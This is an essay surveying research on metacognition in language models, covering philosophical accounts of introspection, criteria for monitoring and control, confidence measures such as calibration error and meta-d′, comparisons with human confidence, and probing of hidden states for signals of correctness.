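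Even a program that passed this test might only contain a better detector. Singh and colleagues borrow an argument from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks what we gain by calling something a representation. A strip made of two metals bends as it warms, so its shape varies reliably with temperature. But calling the shape a representation of temperature adds little unless some larger system uses it to stand in for the temperature.

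Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. This is a serious weakness in a necessary condition. They complain that readers will take a phrase like "introspective awareness" to mean more than the experiments can show, but they don't accuse other researchers of claiming that models meet the condition. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic claims only a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness" for the company's Claude models, and calls it highly unreliable.

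### Would people pass?

The strict view assumes that looking inward is possible, but some philosophers doubt that people do it. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, argues that we learn what we think in much the same way as we learn what other people think. In his account, a single mental faculty interprets the evidence in both cases, including the extra evidence we have about ourselves, such as inner speech and mental images.

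Carruthers relies partly on experiments in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay later reported much weaker opposition to the increase, and sometimes supported it. Students who believed they had little choice reported no such change, although their essays were just as good. Carruthers thinks the first group felt bad about what they had written and picked the answer that made them feel better. With direct access to their real opinion, they would have known they were lying and felt worse.

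A commentator on Carruthers's essay objected that this shows only that we make mistakes about our own thoughts, not that we make as many as we do about other people's. The commentator also asked how anyone could learn that inner speech is a good guide to what they believe without some other way of knowing their beliefs.

A different theory keeps privileged access but gives up looking inward. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, explains it with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks me whether I believe there will be a third world war, I think about world politics and not about my mind. Alex Byrne turned this into a general theory in a 2018 book, *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*. According to Peterson (2018), in a review of *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, Byrne thinks that we find out what we believe by following a rule:

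If p, believe that you believe that p.

Suppose a friend asks the biology student whether she believes that enzymes speed up reactions. She thinks about enzymes, concludes that they do, and replies that she believes it. Her conclusion about herself will almost always be right, even if she is wrong about enzymes, because she can reason this way only if she already takes it to be true that they speed up reactions. It still looks like bad reasoning, because a fact about enzymes is not evidence about what a student believes. The method works only for her, since her friend can't discover what she believes by thinking about enzymes.

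Peterson doubts that the student would still know what she believes once she realised how poor her evidence was, and he sees little reason to think that people usually reason like this.

A strict test could exclude ordinary human self-knowledge if either Carruthers or Byrne is right. Carruthers holds that people represent their beliefs as beliefs but have little privileged access to them. Byrne holds that people have privileged access but don't need a mechanism that inspects their beliefs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of theory and say that their argument applies only to the claim that language models have a dedicated capacity, beyond their ordinary processing, to inspect their hidden states. A model without this capacity might still know itself in one of the ways that people do.

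However, metacognition requires more than following Byrne's rule. The student can follow it perfectly and report all her beliefs correctly without knowing which are false. A model that followed the rule could likewise be honest about what it took to be true and still be very bad at spotting its own errors. To do better, it needs information about how well its processing is going, which it could get from a special mechanism or by interpreting cues, such as whether its drafts agree.

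### Five criteria

These accounts set different requirements, so testing for each one is more useful than choosing one definition and giving a single verdict. The requirements are monitoring and control, from Nelson and Narens's loop; privileged access, from Song and colleagues; and second-order representation, from Singh and colleagues. Generality across tasks is a check on all four, because a model may have learned a response that works on only one kind of question.

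| Criterion | What would satisfy it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The model's confidence is higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, even within one topic | Its confidence is the same for both, or varies only with the topic |
| Control | Changing the confidence signal changes what the model does next, such as whether it declines or checks its work | The model behaves the same way when the signal changes |
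| Privileged access | The model predicts its own errors better than an outsider who has the same text | The outsider predicts them equally well |
| Second-order representation | An internal state tracks how the processing is going, even when researchers separate this from simpler cues, and the model uses it as information about its processing | The state follows a simpler cue, or a detector for that cue explains everything the model does |
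| Generality | The ability carries over to new subjects and formats without retraining | It disappears when the task no longer resembles the training |

Monitoring is the least demanding form of metacognition. It can rest on cues that an outside observer could also see, as students' judgments of learning sometimes do. But a successful linear probe isn't enough to show monitoring, because the model must use the information the probe finds, in what it reports or does.

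To show metacognitive control, researchers have to rule out easier explanations of the behaviour. Aoki and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers used a probe for moral content to calculate a score from a model's hidden states, and the model had to influence that score. The model could have succeeded just by writing an obviously kind sentence, which requires no knowledge of its hidden states. Habits learned in post-training could also explain its behaviour. The test for control therefore involves changing the signal while keeping the question the same.

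The best outsider for testing privileged access is usually another model with the same text and comparable training, since a user could consult that model instead. If the outsider does equally well, the first model may still have access to its own states. As Singh and colleagues say of their own controls, such a result shows only that the task can be done without that access.

Second-order representation will be the hardest to establish. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a state that responds to many kinds of trouble in the model's processing and that the model uses for purposes such as hedging. Suppose a model's "uncertainty" signal is strong whenever a question contains rare words. Researchers could test it with hard questions in common words and easy questions in rare ones. The signal would fail if it tracked the rare words instead of the difficulty. Even if it tracked difficulty,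 it might represent the question and not the model's processing, so researchers would also have to compare the signal for right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions.

Generality is a matter of degree. Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether language models' metacognitive abilities are general or task-specific. People's abilities aren't perfectly general either, as Nelson and Narens found. If a model's confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct in history but not in algebra, we can still call it metacognitive about history.

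### Consciousness

Monitoring also interests philosophers who hold *higher-order* theories of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious when the system is suitably aware of being in it. David Rosenthal, a leading defender of these theories, writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that such awareness is "plainly different from metacognition". A person can be aware of a thought without being able to assess it. She can also monitor thoughts she is unaware of, as when she stops thinking about a problem and the solution comes to her later. A model could therefore meet the first two criteria without having any conscious states, even if a higher-order theory is true. Evidence of second-order representation would be more relevant, but it would settle whether the model was conscious only for someone who already accepted such a theory. All five criteria concern what a model's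 states do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* calls it deeply controversial whether any account of what a mental state does can explain what it is like to have it.

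## Does a model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones?

Monitoring is the easiest of the five criteria to test. A researcher gives a model a few thousand questions, gets a confidence score for each answer, marks the answers, and checks whether confidence was higher for the right ones. The result depends a good deal on how she measures confidence and which statistic she calculates.

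### Three ways to get a confidence

A researcher can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a model that puts 90% of its probability on "C" is 90% confident in that option. A written answer has several tokens, so *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) averages the logarithms of their probabilities, which keeps the score from falling just because an answer is long. Cacioli calls the result a measure of fluency, not a pure metacognitive signal. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of "True".

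She can also ask the same question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and use the share that agree as the confidence. If eight of the ten answers are "Helsinki", the confidence is 80%. Steyvers and Peters point out that Koriat has proposed a similar basis for people's certainty, which may depend on how well the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

Or she can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, and it is the only kind of confidence that most users see. But the numbers are coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5 in 91% of cases on one test. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did so in 61%. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai, with models as recent as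 GPT-5.2, in which over 75% of the confidences on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. Using a scale of 0 to 20 made the confidences more informative.

The methods can give different results for the same answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports a test of models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. The models stated confidences above 80% whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, because a model that answered wrongly had often spread its probability over several options. Someone who looked only at the stated confidences would have concluded that these models hardly monitor themselves.

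Token probabilities are also a flawed measure of confidence when a model reasons in writing. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next "C" is nearly certain, even if the reasoning was weak. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare the two kinds of confidence and ran into this problem.

### Two models with seven right answers

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to its right answers and 85% to its wrong ones.

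| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 points | 29 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Area under the type-2 curve | 0.5 | 1.0 |

To compute the *expected calibration error*, the researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Model A has one bin and no gap. Model B has seven answers at 95%, all right, with a gap of 5 points, and three at 85%, all wrong, with a gap of 85 points. The weighted average is (7 × 5 + 3 × 85) / 10 = 29 points. The result also depends on how wide the bins are. If one bin held the same ten answers, the average confidence would be 92% and the share of right answers 70%, so the error would be only 22 points.

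The *area under the type-2 curve* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. (A type-2 judgment is about the answer, whereas a type-1 judgment is about the question.) Model A produces only ties, so its area is 0.5, which is chance. Model B's right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones, so its area is 1.0. Lowering every confidence by 30 points would leave the area at 1.0, because the measure ignores the overall level of confidence.

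The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Better calibration and better separation both lower the score. Here the models' differences in calibration and separation nearly cancel out, so their scores are almost the same.

Cacioli uses a similar pair of models to argue that the worse model can score better on calibration error. Someone familiar with Model B could accept every answer above 90%, reject the rest, and never go wrong. No cutoff would work like this for Model A. But someone new to Model B would take "85%" at face value and be misled all three times. Calibration matters for that person, but the area is a much closer measure of what the monitoring criterion requires.

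### Correcting for skill

The area has a flaw too, because it rises with the model's skill at the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two options. Half the answers will be right by luck, and even a perfect monitor could not pick them out.

*Signal detection theory* offers a correction. Suppose a model has to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It calls 84% of the positive sentences positive (hits) and 16% of the negative ones (false alarms). Its skill is

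d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is about 2. The theory assumes that each sentence leaves an impression somewhere on a single scale, and that the impressions of positive sentences centre d′ standard deviations above those of negative ones. An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the impression lies from the cutoff between the two answers. If it favours neither answer, its area will be 0.66 when d′ is 1, 0.80 when d′ is 2 and 0.90 when d′ is 3. So a model with an area of 0.90 may be no better at monitoring than one with 0.66. It may just be better at film reviews.

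*Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives *metacognitive efficiency*. A ratio of 1 means that the observer's confidence reflected all the information available for the answer, and Fleming and Lau read 0.7 as a loss of 30%. When Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise to its confidence but not to its decisions, the ratio fell to about 0.64. The ratio can exceed 1, for example when an observer keeps processing the evidence after answering.

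Model B would be unusual on this measure because its area is 1.0. On a two-choice test, 70% right corresponds to a d′ of about 1, for which the ideal area is only 0.67. Model B's confidence ratings must therefore draw on information that it did not use in answering. Switching its three low-confidence answers would make all ten right.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each task used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so each model's confidence reflected much, but not all, of the information behind its answers.

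The area would have given different results. Across models and tasks, it followed d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the area differed clearly between tasks while the ratio stayed about the same. DeepSeek on film reviews had a larger area than Mistral on speech and writing, but a lower ratio.

These scores are respectable, but meta-d′ assumes a first-order ideal observer, like the simplest of Fleming and Daw's three models. We would therefore expect a ratio of 1 from a system with no separate monitor.

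### When the answer is open

Calculating d′ requires two options, which most questions people ask a chatbot don't have. Some researchers therefore treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options. Cacioli did this in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but now rejects it, because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is near 1 regardless of the model. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues turn questions into two-choice ones, which lets them use signal detection but changes the task.

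Cacioli's replacement comes from information theory:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before one sees the confidence, and I is how much seeing it reduces that uncertainty. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 1. Cacioli tested four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 trivia questions, and the scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. The measure works for any kind of question but, unlike the meta-d′ ratio, does not correct for skill. In this experiment, it ranked the models in the same order as the plain area.

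When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, and Gemma 2's rose from 63% to 80%.

Open answers are also harder to mark, and bad marking can produce false findings. Cacioli's original scoring program often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Compared with human markers, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Better marking raised Mistral's accuracy from 43% to 56%, and its confidence dropped from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. The apparent pattern that less accurate models have more informative confidence largely disappeared. The survey by Liu and colleagues still relies on some of the older results.

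Small or easy tests also make it hard to measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because they produce few wrong answers. If a model makes four mistakes in a hundred questions, researchers have only four wrong answers on which to check its confidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses the area as its main measure and treats the meta-d′ ratio as exploratory, because the pilot had few questions, the models got nearly everything right in some conditions, and their confidences covered only a narrow range. More tests will have this problem as models improve.

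### From 2022 to GPT-5

The optimistic case began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being true, also gave encouraging results on open questions. Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before any answer was proposed. These predictions rose, as they should, when the researchers supplied a relevant document or a hint. They carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were poorly calibrated.

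Later tests of stated confidence found a good deal of overconfidence. Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to eleven models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 59%, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

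Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to study this while controlling difficulty. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Actuarial tables supply the true probability. The models' confidence was higher for the 20-year range than for the 1-year range, but the difference was much too small. They gave a probability of 34% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was under 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

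If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will respond too weakly when a task gets harder or easier. That is enough to produce overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones, without anything like pride. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation for both models and people, though they also suspect that training on human ratings may raise models' confidence.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) covers nine recent models, which rated their confidence before and after reasoning about each question. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, though not steadily for every model, and the pattern was clearer for the later rating. That difference is consistent with reasoning adding information about whether the answer is right.

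### Does long reasoning help?

Several results suggest that a model's confidence does separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six others. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, stated about the same confidence however wide the range was, while DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost as much as it should have. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning ones on six datasets and also found that the reasoning models expressed their confidence more accurately.

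The benefit seems to depend on the task and the training. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved calibration on science questions. The gains were less consistent on factual questions, where small models trained to imitate written reasoning were often worse calibrated than ordinary chat models, and open reasoning models answered "I don't know" much less often. A plausible explanation is that more reasoning can expose a mistake in a calculation, but it can't supply a date the model never learned, and it may well produce a plausible argument for the wrong one.

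In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha and colleagues ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better but were not reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some series the smallest models were the best at it. Sha and colleagues attribute this to long, deterministic reasoning, which they say improved the answers but interfered with judging them. When they trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models acquired the same weakness.

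Liu and colleagues note that Sha's experiments used only tasks in which models manipulate digits, so the trade-off may not hold elsewhere. Part of the conflict may also come from the measures. A model can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence equally on every answer, which doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. But such a uniform shift can't explain the LifeEval correlations, because it wouldn't change them. Liu and colleagues also describe a study by Barkan and colleagues in which leading models predicted their own success at tasks better than chance, and reasoning models had no advantage. The safest conclusion is that long reasoning often improves stated confidence, but that its effect on a new kind of task needs to be checked.

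### Compared with people

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in five areas, including American football, a drawing game and factual questions. In the football study, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winners of a week's games and then estimated how many of their predictions would be right.

| | Right | Estimated | Average error of the estimate |
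|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

ChatGPT was better calibrated than people, but its estimates hardly changed from week to week while its results varied a lot, so it looks rather like Model A. In a poster on the same research, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) report that neither the people nor the chatbots were much good at telling which of their football predictions would come true. The correlations between confidence and success ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect. The study had only nine or ten weeks of data per chatbot, so small differences mean little.

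People and chatbots both tended to predict higher scores than they got, but they differed most clearly after the task, when only the people adjusted their estimates. In Cash's example from Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people who expected to get 18 questions right and got 15 would afterwards estimate about 16. Estimating a score after the task is a more demanding test of monitoring than predicting it, because a prediction could rest on a general belief about one's abilities.

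Cash and colleagues suggest a reason, building on Koriat's account of how people use cues to make judgments. A chatbot can learn from its training text which questions tend to be hard, but they presume that it lacks cues from the experience of answering, such as how quickly an answer came to mind. Behaviour alone can't confirm this, because it concerns what goes on inside a model.

Other studies also found that models' stated confidence responds to the wrong things. Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. When told to answer as an expert or a layman, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, the models shifted their confidence to fit the stereotype. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Prasad and Nguyen in which models grew more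 certain as they debated each other, until the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 100%.

People's confidence does not always track accuracy better than models' does. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested whether models and neuroscientists could identify which version of an abstract contained the real result. The researchers measured a model's confidence by how much more probability it assigned to one version than the other. For both models and experts, higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

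Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 could describe how it had weighed different factors in a decision about as well as people can, but GPT-4o could not. All of these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so a failure by ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4o is weak evidence about those models.

### Hard questions and forecasts

A model can get good scores even if its confidence reflects only how hard the questions are. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 easy questions correctly and 50 of 100 hard ones, giving 90% confidence on every easy question and 50% on every hard one. Its calibration would be perfect, and the area under its ROC curve would be 0.74, close to the 0.78 that Steyvers and Peters show for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. Yet within each group, its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. A teacher who knew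 the subject could have supplied the same numbers without ever seeing the model.

Correcting for skill doesn't remove this problem. Meta-d′ adjusts for a model's overall performance, but Fleming and Lau assume that all the questions are about equally difficult, so that changes in confidence come from inside the observer. Trivia and exam questions vary widely in difficulty. Sorting them by topic helps a little. Confidence was informative in every subject area for Cacioli's four models, though least in science and technology, but each area still contained easy and hard questions.

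LifeEval asks a model how confident it is that its guess of a person's age at death is correct to within a stated range. A guess is more likely to be correct to within 20 years than to within 1, and the right confidence can be calculated from the guess, the range and a table of death rates. Getting it right is useful evidence that the model understands mortality and can handle probabilities, but it doesn't require the model to know anything about itself, since an actuary could do the same calculation for anyone's guess.

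The same is true of forecasting in general. Someone who is 80% sure that the home team will win may be thinking only about the two teams, because the probability that her prediction is right is the same as the probability that the home team wins. A good forecaster has accurate first-order uncertainty about the world. Estimating her own reliability is a further step, such as judging that her 80% predictions come true only 65% of the time, or that she tends to overrate teams she has watched recently.

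The same applies to questions that aren't about the future. To estimate P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, a model might have to judge whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, which is a question about Australia rather than about the model. P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, sounds more like self-knowledge because there is no proposed answer to assess. But a model could predict P(IK) from the question alone if it had learned that answers to obscure questions are usually wrong.

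Servajean and Servajean argue that if confidence reliably predicts errors, users can rely on it to manage risk, regardless of the process behind it. That seems right for a fixed set of familiar questions. But the process matters when a model gets an easy-looking question wrong, perhaps because of a gap in its training or a slip halfway through a calculation. If its confidence is based on how hard such questions usually are, it will be high, and the user will have no warning. To find out whether a model does better, researchers have to compare its confidence in right and wrong answers to equally hard questions, as Kepecs and colleagues did with rats.

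## Where inside the model does its confidence come from?

Suppose a model answers two equally obscure questions about bird migration. It gives 90% confidence in the first answer and 60% in the second, and only the first is right. The difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference in confidence. The model may have used information about how it produced each answer, or the ratings may have matched the results by chance. Researchers look for the source of such ratings by reading the model's hidden states and by changing them.

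### Reading correctness from hidden states

Information about correctness is easy to find in a model's hidden states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B each question 50 times, without mentioning confidence, to measure how often it answered correctly. They then trained a linear probe to predict this success rate from the hidden states, and its predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.80. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes did better than the models' stated confidence on three kinds of task. The probes were also better calibrated when they used hidden states from after the model had solved a problem rather than before.

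But a probe can succeed by learning only about the questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that usually fails on questions about people's fields of work. A probe can learn to predict failure on every such question, including one about Abraham Lincoln, even if the model knows the answer. Similarly, if the hard questions in a test are all about events after the model's training data ends, a probe only has to detect that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, topic and length, and counts only the probe's improvement over that classifier.

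The wording of an answer can also reveal the model's confidence. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer did at least as well as probes on hidden states.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out difficulty as the reason a model's hidden states predict correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to what question difficulty already predicted, but they did help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

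Another language model is a stronger baseline than a list of features. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of a different model that had read the same question. Across all questions, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. But the three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that in effect predicted Gemma's success would usually be right about Llama's too.

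Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In predicting a model's success on these questions, its own states had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's states for facts and none for mathematics. This is some evidence that a model's hidden states hold private information about what it can recall. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret, though, because the selection handicaps predictions made from the other model's states. Llama fails every selected question that Gemma gets right, so signs of Gemma's success in Gemma's states are misleading when used to predict Llama's.

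A model may not use even the private information it has. A LessWrong post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, describes a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

### Familiar names

One of the first signals shown to affect a model's behaviour marks whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found features that carry this signal using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When the researchers used these features to steer the model, it refused to answer questions about names it knew.

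Ferrando and colleagues suggest that such features are a form of self-knowledge, because they represent what the model can recall. They would be useful to a model deciding whether to answer, but recognising a person's name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, show that the same association can lead a model to both true and false answers. A model's training text often mentions Barack Obama and Chicago together, which helps the model say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago but can also lead it to say that he was born there.

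To find errors of this kind, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the prediction changed. A large change meant the model had relied on something it associated with the name. Wrong answers based on such associations had hidden states much like those of right answers. On Llama, error-detection methods scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association.

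Training ran into the same difficulty. A model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to the second kind of error, but only 33% of those that had led to errors like the one about Obama. Errors like the Obama one made up 14% of answers about the best-known subjects and 1% of answers about the least known, so they are most common where the subject's name is familiar and doesn't prompt the model to refuse.

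### When does the model form its confidence?

A model could produce a confidence rating in two ways. It could assess the question and answer from scratch when asked for a rating, or it could form an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B.

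Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A hidden state can depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the state at the line break can't reflect the request. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have begun its assessment before anyone asked for it. The researchers intervened in several ways:

- **Steering.** Pushing the state at the line break towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering the last token before the rating worked best later, in layers 30 to 35, and steering the token just after the line break did nothing.
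- **Swapping.** The researchers took the state at the line break from a question on which the model had low confidence and inserted it while the model was rating an answer it had been sure of. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no such effect.
- **Blocking.** When the researchers stopped the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, the rating changed no more often than in a control. With a shorter prompt, cutting that token off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in the control.

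In these models, then, the rating depends at least partly on a state that the model forms just after answering, and is not simply a guess made from the question when someone asks for it. Most of the results held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Kumaran and colleagues consider this state the main route to the rating, but not the only one. The interventions had only partial effects, and with the longer prompt, cutting off the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the many tokens in between.

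Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but these percentages don't show that the additional information is about correctness.

A follow-up gives better evidence that the model evaluates its answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B check its own trivia answers. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers it would reject. They scored 0.48, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.96 for a probe of its activations at the line break. When the model answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

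Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the language model has second-order confidence in Fleming and Daw's sense. Their results are evidence against the simplest first-order model, but they also fit the post-decisional model, because at the line break the network can process the question again together with the finished answer.

The evaluation also doesn't seem to depend on the answer being the model's own. Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own mistakes. It may be running a general check on answers, which would give it no obvious advantage in judging its own.

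### Correctness or commitment?

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested what a model's confidence rating measures. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". It had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

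The ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an average difference of 0.16 in the area under the curve. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, even if they are genuine but noisy estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer, with a median score of 0.64, but its score for predicting correctness was 0.49.

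Hidden states in Gemma 4 31B also predicted the model's later choice better than they predicted correctness. Just after the answer, a probe for the choice scored 0.94, while a probe for correctness scored 0.66. Kumaran also steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probabilities, and this changed how often it withheld answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported that steering a signal based on Gemma 3's answer probabilities changed how often that model declined to answer. Stated confidence thus seems to draw on a real internal state, but one that reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

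Miao and Ungar found that the direction in Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states that predicted success was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted stated confidence. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on trivia from 48% to 88%. They conclude that models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to put it into words. The steering result shows that the confidence direction affects what the model says. The angle is weaker evidence that the two signals are separate, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and two probes can be nearly perpendicular even when their readings rise and fall together.

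A probe meant to detect whether an answer is correct may pick up how committed the model is to that answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then asked the model the same questions again without retraining the probe. The model stuck to a wrong answer on 80 questions, and the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose on 79 of them. Tran did not find this pattern reliably in four other models, so it is a reason for caution about probes but not a general result.

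### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model's own signals are poor estimates of correctness, developers might try to train better ones. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, studied what models learn from such training. They used ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and five datasets of multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered medicine, while academic subjects and arithmetic had two each, one with four options per question and one with ten.

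The models answered directly, without written reasoning. For each question, Yax and colleagues calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the model gave to the options. *Accuracy* was the probability of the right option. *Output consistency* measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

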